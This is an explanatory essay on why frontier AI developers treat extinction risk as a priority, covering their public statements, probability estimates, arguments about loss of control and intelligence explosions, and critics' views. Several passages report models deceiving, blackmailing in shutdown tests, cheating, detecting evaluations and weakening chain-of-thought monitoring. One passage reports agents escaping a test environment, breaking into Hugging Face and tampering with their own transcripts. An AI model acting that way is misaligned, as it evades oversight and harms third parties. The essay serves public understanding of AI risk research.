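# Why frontier AI developers prioritise extinction-level risk, and how insiders' views differ from public concern

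## What developers have said about extinction, and the terms they use

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The heads of several of these companies have said publicly that AI could one day kill every human. Their best-known joint statement is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The signatories want "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

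The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of three leading developers among the statement's signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. In its list of names, the centre noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

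The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is deliberately a single short sentence. Its preamble says that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared that concern. The sentence therefore gives no probability, date, policy or account of how AI would kill anyone, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked almost at once whether it was a marketing ploy. The centre has since added the word "extinction" to the title as well, making it the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

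### Extinction, catastrophe and "doom"

Three terms in this debate are easy to confuse. Extinction-level risk is the chance of an event that kills all or nearly all humans. Existential risk is the chance of extinction or any equally permanent loss, such as humanity losing control of its future, even if billions of people live on. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm that humanity would survive, such as an attack that kills thousands or millions.

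An extinction-level event would leave nobody, or almost nobody, to recover. An engineered virus that killed eight million people would be a horror on the scale of a major war, but 999 in every thousand people would still be alive, with working hospitals and governments. Amodei has often talked about disasters that humanity would survive. In 2025 he spoke of "threats to the lives of millions of people" and said that this was what Anthropic was mostly worried about. The quotation comes from the Future of Life Institute's record of company statements up to November 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its choice of quotations deserves some caution.

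Discussions of how AI might do such damage usually name two routes, misuse and loss of control, as in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Misuse means that people deliberately cause harm with the help of an AI system, for example by designing a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer stop or correct them. The suspected cause is usually misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Researchers call the work of preventing it alignment. Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

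Altman has described loss of control as people handing over power more than AI seizing it. In a podcast interview covered in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he imagined people who "intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control of the future" to far more capable systems. Speakers often run loss of control and extinction together, though they are separate events. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without better alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as saying that "most people could die" after that, which is a possibility rather than a prediction and falls short of extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reported that Altman's other great fear is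 AI concentrating enormous power in one person, company or country. If that became permanent, it would count as existential even if nobody died.

P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Axios notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Comparing two people's numbers therefore may not show whether they agree. When asked for his own number on stage in Washington in September 2025, Amodei replied "I really hate that term" and then gave one, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

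### The companies' positions, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI has changed its tone more than the other companies whose heads signed. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023) took the remark to be at least partly a joke. In early 2023 Altman gave plainer warnings, telling an interviewer that the worst case was "lights out" for humanity. That year he also asked senators for federal licensing of AI, and OpenAI published a plan to proceed as if the risks were existential.

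By 2025 Sam Altman had softened his public statements about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute records him telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and writing in a post called "The Gentle Singularity" that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presented him as a realistic optimist, in contrast to an alarmed Amodei. OpenAI's own documents softened less. In November 2025 the company wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that no one should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them.

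The warnings came back in 2026. In July agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. In September he told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, wrote that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. By November Altman was saying that it would be "very bad" if the companies and the world treated the next four years as they had the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam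 Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Although Altman warns about extinction, his position is not quite what it was in early 2023. He also told Fortune that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, posed no existential threat, and that OpenAI had never taken a 10% risk of destroying humanity and never would.

Anthropic's position has hardly changed. Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two to three years. When he published a 20,000-word essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in January 2026, Fortune (2026) observed that he had been warning for years about AI's main dangers, including chemical and biological weapons and AI escaping human control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he also insisted he was optimistic about humanity getting through, provided that AI leaders and governments were candid. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On The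 Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei wrote of "autonomy" where he could have written "everyone dies", which made the message easy to ignore for readers who did not want to hear it. Amodei also hedges throughout the essay and says outright that he does not mean to suggest that what he describes is even likely.

Amodei was blunter in September 2026. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" he asked the industry to slow down, and in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. His most concrete warning was that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet. That would be an enormous disaster, but it is not a claim about extinction.

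On 26 October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the filing's warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the warning is conditional on advanced AI systems lacking adequate safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them run with great autonomy. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that they mention existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought that the company was playing the danger down.

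Google DeepMind and its parent company have spoken differently about AI's risks. Hassabis has said that the world must take them as seriously as climate change, and has compared AI to nuclear energy, useful and potentially "terribly destructive". In 2025 Google DeepMind twice updated its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said at a summit in Paris that year that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The Future of Life Institute uses this evidence to contrast the two men, but that slightly overstates the difference, because Pichai also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Hassabis approved of the direction of Amodei's call to slow down but thought the details needed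 work, according to a second-hand account in the show notes of Geek News Central's *They're Building Skynet!! #1879* (2026). In July Hassabis had suggested a 30-day assessment window before any company releases a frontier model.

At xAI, the warnings come from Elon Musk. According to the institute, the company itself publishes nothing on extreme risks. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and told senators in 2023 that the chance of it killing everyone was above zero. He responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right."

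Meta's leaders, by contrast, played down existential risk. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called existential fears "complete B.S." in 2024 and said that researchers should first have a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, spoke of a "moral panic". Mark Zuckerberg was milder. He thought the concern about bioweapons made sense, and he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company getting very strong AI than about AI deceiving people, which he classed among "longer-term theoretical risks". LeCun, who made the harshest of these remarks, has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs.

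Nvidia, which sells the chips developers use to train their models, has also been optimistic. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, quarrelled with Amodei over the warnings in 2025. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), Amodei called one account of his own views "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and claimed to be the real optimist of the two. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years, and Amodei thinks only AI can solve biological problems that difficult.

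### The probabilities

The leaders were answering different questions, though newspapers often list their numbers side by side. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He didn't specify a time period. The two probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome, so his answer looks more like a statement of mood than a forecast.

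Musk has given nearly the same odds for AI going bad and for the annihilation of humanity. In Riyadh in October 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). A few months later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the annihilation of humanity, and he said "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", in five to ten years (Reilly, *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*).

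Hinton doesn't run an AI company, but reporters usually quote him alongside the men who do. His December 2024 estimate, reported in the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, is explicitly about extinction. The newspaper says it is worse than his earlier 10%, but describes that earlier figure as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", so even this comparison may mix two events. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% for extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

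| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Musk, October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None given | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Musk, 2025 | 10–20% | Annihilation of humanity | Five to ten years | Reilly |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | Irish Examiner |

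When these figures are repeated, it becomes less clear which event and which period they refer to. Shontell gives Amodei's p(doom) as 10 to 25%, which a reader could easily take for the chance that everyone dies. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher who backed a resigning colleague put the chance of extinction within the next decade, or by about 2036, above 10%. Days later, Altman discussed a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, about six years sooner. He called such a risk "unacceptable" and said he did not know how anyone could make the estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

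Hinton more or less agrees with him about the method, telling CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Averaging these guesses would not be sensible, but they do show that Amodei, Musk and Hinton consider the chance of a terrible outcome far from negligible.

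### What it means to prioritise a risk

A company that prioritises extinction risk might rank it above every other danger, spend more on it than on anything else, or only refuse to ignore it. These are very different commitments, and the sources don't consistently distinguish them. In the 2023 statement, extinction risk should be "a" global priority "alongside" others, with none ranked first. The headline of its press release goes further and puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, asks for the same level of effort that the world has given to nuclear war, which is a claim about resources.

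The companies' wording is just as loose. When Amodei said what Anthropic was mostly worried about, he was ranking dangers, but the one he put first was a threat to millions of lives. Anthropic's share filing shows only that the company will not omit existential risk. Firms about to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Zuckerberg said that Meta focuses more on "the types of risks we see today". He gave lower priority to the danger that AI might one day deceive people, but he did not deny it.

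Altman has gone further, promising that if safety required it, he would stand before OpenAI's investors, apologise, and make a decision "extremely against" their financial interest. The closest thing to a measured sacrifice in the company's recent statements is smaller and concerns security. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that after the Hugging Face break-in the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

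## The developers' case from loss of control

Company heads rarely set out their case for extinction-level risk step by step. Pieced together from what people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written, the version that runs through loss of control looks roughly like this:

1. AI systems more capable than any human at most intellectual work may arrive within years.
2. Training does not reliably fix what such systems pursue.
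3. Systems that pursued the wrong things could overpower humans.
4. Humans could not undo the loss.
5. So even a modest probability of it deserves priority.

Amodei's long January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is the fullest statement from a company head. It covers most of the developers' case from loss of control, and Amodei is unusually frank about which popular arguments he finds weak.

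### The country of geniuses

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and could work alone for weeks on a single task. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

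To show why that would be dangerous, he asks the reader to imagine that such a country appeared around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any living scientist or statesman. The reader plays a national security adviser who has to report on it. The adviser would want to know what the country intended, and whether it could dominate the world through weapons, hacking, propaganda or manufacturing. Other worries include terrorists hiring the geniuses or a dictator owning them. He thinks a competent report would describe the country as the most serious security threat in a century, possibly ever.

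People already take seriously the risk of a hostile power conquering its neighbours, and a cleverer, faster AI ought to worry them more. Although software has no body, Amodei argues that it could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up the design of robots, or get people to act for it, since plenty of people already carry out the wishes of someone they have never met.

The comparison is persuasive, but it assumes that 50 million copies of a model would have a government and some common purpose, as a country does, and they might have neither. Amodei concedes that the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. His figures for speed are also inconsistent. He gives 10 to 100 times human speed in the definition and "hundreds of times" in the thought experiment, but puts the country's advantage over its rivals at ten to one.

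### How soon it might happen

Amodei thinks there is a "decent chance" that powerful AI will arrive within one or two years and a very strong chance that it will arrive within the next few, though he thinks it could take considerably longer. For about a decade, AI has improved predictably as companies have trained models with more computing power. AI also now writes much of Anthropic's code, so it is already helping to build its successors, and Amodei thinks it may be only a year or two from building them by itself.

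*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines that feedback loop. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own progress so sharply that years of advances happen in months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior people at two rival companies, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

They begin by estimating how many researchers' work AI could do. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, and a model uses around 500,000 of them on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is enough to do the daily work of 20 million researchers, though they say the figure could be ten times higher or lower. They assume that the AI systems match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

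Such a workforce might still run out of easy discoveries. To see which effect wins, Chan and colleagues let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour, and write

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how well extra labour pays off and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E rises in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and if it is below 1, progress fades.

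Historical data on three subfields of AI research give average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress by then would be more than ten times as fast as today.

This result is startling, but the data behind it are thin. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, which would mean no explosion. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which the authors say may inflate their estimate. Experiments need computing power, a training run can last three months or more, and some tasks may resist automation. Even superhuman systems would have to wait for laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulators. The authors call the evidence preliminary and mixed.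 Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are bolder. They titled a November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

Humans could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that millions of AIs no cleverer than people might be enough, if they ran large parts of the economy and the weapons systems. An explosion would mainly make mistakes harder to catch. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly warns that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, securing them, monitoring them and shaping their behaviour will matter much more.

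### Whether training can fix what a model pursues

A very capable system that did what people wanted would not take over. Amodei therefore thinks the key question is how likely AI is to choose to act against humans, and he starts by rejecting two answers.

Amodei thinks the evidence of the last few years refutes the view that AI systems simply do what their makers train them to do, and so could no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner could. Developers have seen models flatter and deceive users, cheat on tests and attempt blackmail, though nobody set out to build models that did these things. He thinks training a model is more like growing something than building it.

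Others argue that disaster is inevitable. They reason that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model would therefore learn to seek power in general, continue to do so in the real world and take control from humans, perhaps destroying them as a side effect. Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. In more than a decade of building AI, he has learned that tidy theories about it often turn out wrong. He objects in particular to the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find instead that a model picks up many humanlike characters, or "personas", in pre-training, when it learns from an enormous body of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among them.

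He believes a weaker claim, that models behave strangely for many reasons and some of this behaviour will be coherent, persistent and destructive. The argument does not require predicting which behaviour that will be. He calls the combination of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" a recipe for existential danger. For example, a model that has read a lot of science fiction about robot rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel. Another might push a moral idea too far and conclude that humans deserve extermination for the way they treat animals, or might decide that it is playing a video game that it wins by eliminating everyone else. He compares this to bringing up children, a few of whom do not absorb the rule against harming people.

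The weaker claim is easier to defend because it does not depend on any one mechanism, but it is also harder to quantify. "Some fraction" of strange behaviours could mean a third of them or a millionth. Amodei writes of a "measurable probability" but does not give a figure.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reaches much the same conclusion through a more technical argument. He too describes AI as "grown more than designed", and he sees the difficulty as generalisation, or whether a model that behaves well in the situations its training covered will also behave well in new ones. Developers now use two main methods. The first rewards a model for actions that fit a written set of principles, usually as judged by another AI. This works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. The second steers a model towards the well-behaved parts of what it learned from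 human writing. Pachocki worries that further training on very hard objectives may then teach the model to adjust its seemingly good reasoning until it permits whatever achieves the goal.

OpenAI's main check is to read the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while reasoning. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Trainers have to supervise those messages, which encourages models to tidy up what they write. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

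Pachocki writes about keeping humans in control and does not mention extinction. But in July 2023, in the post announcing its "superalignment" team, OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves.

### Artificial tests, rival AIs and testing before release

Critics of this research say that the worst behaviour has appeared only in contrived experiments designed to provoke it, and that the results are therefore unsurprising. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, and Claude deceived and undermined the company's staff. In another, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Models from the other big developers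 often did the same.

Amodei replies that ordinary training may also contain traps that look obvious only afterwards, and he gives an example from Anthropic's real training environments. The company told Claude not to cheat in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome there because it helped the researchers understand the environments. The episode supports his point about unforeseen traps, though Anthropic did find and fix this one.

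A more hopeful idea is that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as people do. Amodei doubts this because companies use similar training methods, which may all fail in the same way, and because most systems may be built on a few base models. Where attack is easier than defence, a few bad systems could do great damage even if most were good. He adds that some historical figures came close to taking over the world despite the balance of power between humans. None of them succeeded, which somewhat weakens the point.

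Finally, Amodei argues that testing before release may not catch misalignment, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was in a test during some of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. When researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. This reply is the best supported of those he gives, because the researchers changed the model's belief directly and observed the effect on its behaviour.

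### The Hugging Face incident

Some of these worries became real outside the laboratory in July 2026, with the break-in at Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on tests of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got internet access without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. Pachocki adds that they kept to one boundary, against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

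This is good evidence that training does not reliably control behaviour. One rule carried over to the new situation but others did not, which is the failure of generalisation that Pachocki describes. Many copies of a model also worked together without being asked to, which makes the idea of a "country" a little less far-fetched than it seemed in January. If agents will tamper with transcripts, developers also have less reason to trust tests that rely on those transcripts.

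It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were carrying out hacking tests and went far beyond their limits, but neither account suggests that they meant to harm anybody. They also did not establish themselves beyond OpenAI's reach. Chan and colleagues mention lasting networks of AI systems outside their operators' computers only as something that more capable systems might form. Breaking into a company's servers also requires far less capability than killing eight billion people.

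### From lost control to extinction

Software companies normally release a product, watch for problems and fix them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this "observe and mitigate" method for severe harms, which it defines as those consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work.) The method would fail if the harm were human extinction, because nobody would be left to respond. The company therefore calls for precaution and concentrates on misuse and misalignment as the two main sources of danger. It leaves society to decide exactly how bad a harm must be to count as severe.

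The numbered argument still has a gap, because people could permanently lose control and survive. Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI systems running the world while humans live on in something like a wildlife refuge, or humans escaping to other planets. Chan and colleagues mention extinction only as the extreme end of a range of outcomes. Someone who sees a 10% chance of permanent loss of control, and a one-in-five chance that such a loss would kill everyone, should therefore put the chance of extinction from loss of control at 2%.

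There are still reasons to expect deaths. AI systems use electricity, land and machinery that people also want, and people would presumably try to take back control, which would give even an indifferent system a motive to stop them. This makes conflict likely, but the losing side would not necessarily die out.

### Four ways to survive

Arguments for doom tend to sound speculative, so Cappelen and colleagues turned the exercise round and asked what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They found four main stories:

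- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, which they call a technical plateau.
- Humanity bans the research, which they call a cultural plateau.
- Powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy people.
- Powerful AI with bad goals arrives, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Each story has difficulties. Enormous amounts of money and talent are now going into overcoming any scientific barrier. A ban requires worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing. A frightening accident might help bring about that agreement, just as Three Mile Island turned Americans against building nuclear power plants.

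Alignment is less demanding than it sounds, since AI that was merely indifferent to people would be enough. But companies have no use for indifferent AI and would keep building AI that serves their interests, often against other people's. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the view that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse by humans more likely.

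Oversight has to keep working for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues consider a span of thousands of years, over which small risks accumulate. If the risk of destruction is 0.1% each year and the years are independent, the total risk over a thousand years is about 63%.

Humanity is doomed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of doom is the product of four probabilities of failure. If each is 0.5, the probability of doom is 6.25% (0.5⁴), and if each is 0.9, it is about 66% (0.9⁴). The table shows Cappelen and colleagues' calculations for five imaginary people, with each story's chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

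| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though their estimates for each story differ only by a factor of nine. (The paper's text mistakenly applies the 6,561 to survival.) The paper argues that the strong optimist is unreasonably confident. Even if science or a ban has an 80% chance of stopping dangerous AI, keeping the chance of doom at or below 5% requires alignment or oversight to succeed in at least 75% of the remaining cases.

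Readers who plug in their own numbers can easily make the mistake of treating the stories' failures as independent. The paper's probabilities are conditional, so its calculations allow for the stories failing together. Estimating how likely each story is to fail on its own and multiplying the results does not. For example, if AI is equally likely to be a hard problem, in which case each story fails 90% of the time, or an easy one, in which case each fails 10% of the time, then each story fails half the time on average. But the chance that all four fail is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, or about 33%, more than five times the 6.25% that independence gives.

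Such a common cause is quite plausible. If AI systems are in conflict with people over who is in charge, that conflict will make them hard to align and hard to oversee. Cappelen and colleagues grant that their challenges to the alignment and oversight stories overlap. Dependence between the stories can also make humanity's survival more likely, for instance if a visible failure of oversight leads to a ban in time.

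The result also depends on how many survival stories are counted. Adding a fifth at 50% lowers the probability of doom to about 3%, and with eight it is 0.4%. The authors acknowledge that there may be other survival stories and leave readers to include them. Their definition of "doom" also covers near-extinction and a total loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years, so their 5% is not comparable to Hinton's estimate for extinction within three decades. The model is most useful for showing which survival story an optimist relies on.

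### Eighty million expected deaths

The case for giving a modest probability of extinction high priority usually rests on expected deaths, which are the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI kills them all comes to 80 million expected deaths. By the same measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance is as bad as the certain death of eight million people. Strictly speaking, spending should depend on how much it reduces the risk. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, while a risk that nobody could reduce would deserve no money, however large it was.

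Amodei does not make this calculation in his case for taking misalignment seriously. He writes that "a credible risk of danger" is enough for Anthropic to bear quite significant costs. He wants stronger evidence before governments impose heavy costs on everyone, including people who do not believe in the danger and might be right. His position and Google DeepMind's are both closer to ordinary precaution than to expected-value reasoning.

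One objection to this calculation is that the 1% is made up. The eight billion is a count, but the probability isn't based on any record of past cases, and Hinton himself calls such figures wild guesses. If the probability were one in 100,000, the result would fall from 80 million to 80,000. Defenders reply that a company that declines to name a probability still has to decide how much to spend, and so treats the risk as having some size. That seems right, but it only shows that people must make a judgement, not that 1% is a better estimate than any other number. A result like 80 million can also look much better founded than it is.

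A different objection is that tiny chances of huge losses would dominate every choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. In the standard illustration, Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens some enormous harm if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if the harm is big enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth outweighs the loss of your wallet.

If only people now alive count, the loss cannot exceed eight billion lives, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, which is sad but would not outweigh other concerns. If a hundred trillion future people also count, the expected loss from the same chance rises to about 100,000 lives. Amodei and Musk also speak of probabilities between 10% and 25%, though for rather different events. The charge of fanaticism therefore mostly does not apply to them, although they are still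 open to the charge of inventing numbers.

The developers' case does not depend on valuing future generations. Amodei argues from national security, and Pachocki wants most of OpenAI's attention on the next few years. Amodei is plainly thinking of a long future when he writes about civilisation surviving its adolescence, but his argument would stand without it. Valuing future people makes more difference to how disasters are ranked. If only present lives count, extinction is slightly worse than a disaster that kills 99% of humanity, because it differs only in the number of dead. Anyone who thinks extinction is far worse must place some value on the people who would never live.

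### AI as an ordinary technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the argument at a much earlier step. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but they object to treating it as a separate species or as a potential superintelligence with a will of its own. They use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

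Their main reason is that researchers may produce new methods quickly, but hospitals, banks and governments are slow to adopt them, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. An AI system will normally have to prove reliable on less important tasks before anyone puts it in charge of something important. For humans to lose control, many organisations would have to hand power to systems with poor records, and they would have time to notice what they were doing. This amounts to a survival story that Cappelen and colleagues do not quite list, in which AI becomes very capable but people never give it enough power to destroy them.

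*ai is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first and that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may be correct. But the author argues that a gradual start does not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

AI companies are themselves adopting AI very fast, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI wrote only a few per cent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Slow adoption in hospitals offers no protection against what happens inside those companies. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in also used internet access that nobody had given them. But writing code and breaking into one company are modest powers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument looks much stronger for the physical world,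 where most of the power that could kill people lies.

### Critics who think Amodei is too calm

Other critics think Amodei understates the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would by default kill everyone, says the pessimists' case does not depend on a machine that pursues only one goal, because a system with many goals has just as much use for power. His reasoning goes back to work by Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, which Cappelen and colleagues also cite, arguing that more resources and more control will usually help an intelligent system, whatever its goals.

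On this view, the mix of humanlike personas that Anthropic finds in today's models is not very reassuring, because it may reflect the models' limitations and could disappear as they become more capable and consistent. Pessimists also object that the "country of geniuses" scenario seems to assume AI stops improving once that country arrives. Fifty million brilliant researchers working day and night would presumably start building better AI at once, and within a year or so the national security adviser might be dealing with a very different AI.

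The disagreement is about how models much more capable than today's will behave, so nobody can settle it by studying present ones. The pessimists are right that power is still useful to a model with a mixture of goals. But a trained model will not necessarily always pursue power because it is useful, particularly if training also shapes how the model goes about its work, as Amodei believes it does. His weaker claim would justify considerable caution even if the pessimists were wrong. If they are right, he is seriously mistaken to think humanity's odds are good and to prefer starting with laws that mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

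## The developers' case from mass-casualty attacks

Even an AI model perfectly aligned with its users' wishes could help to kill a great many people, because some users might want to. Amodei treats this as a separate danger in his January essay, and biological weapons worry him most. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, but he expects them to kill far fewer people than biological weapons would and thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up.

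### Motive and ability

Killing on a vast scale takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks one person rarely has both. Anyone able to release a plague today is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill as many people as he can, but a school shooting is about the limit of his ability. An AI model could give him the biologist's ability by guiding him through the work for weeks or months, much as technical support guides someone through repairing a computer.

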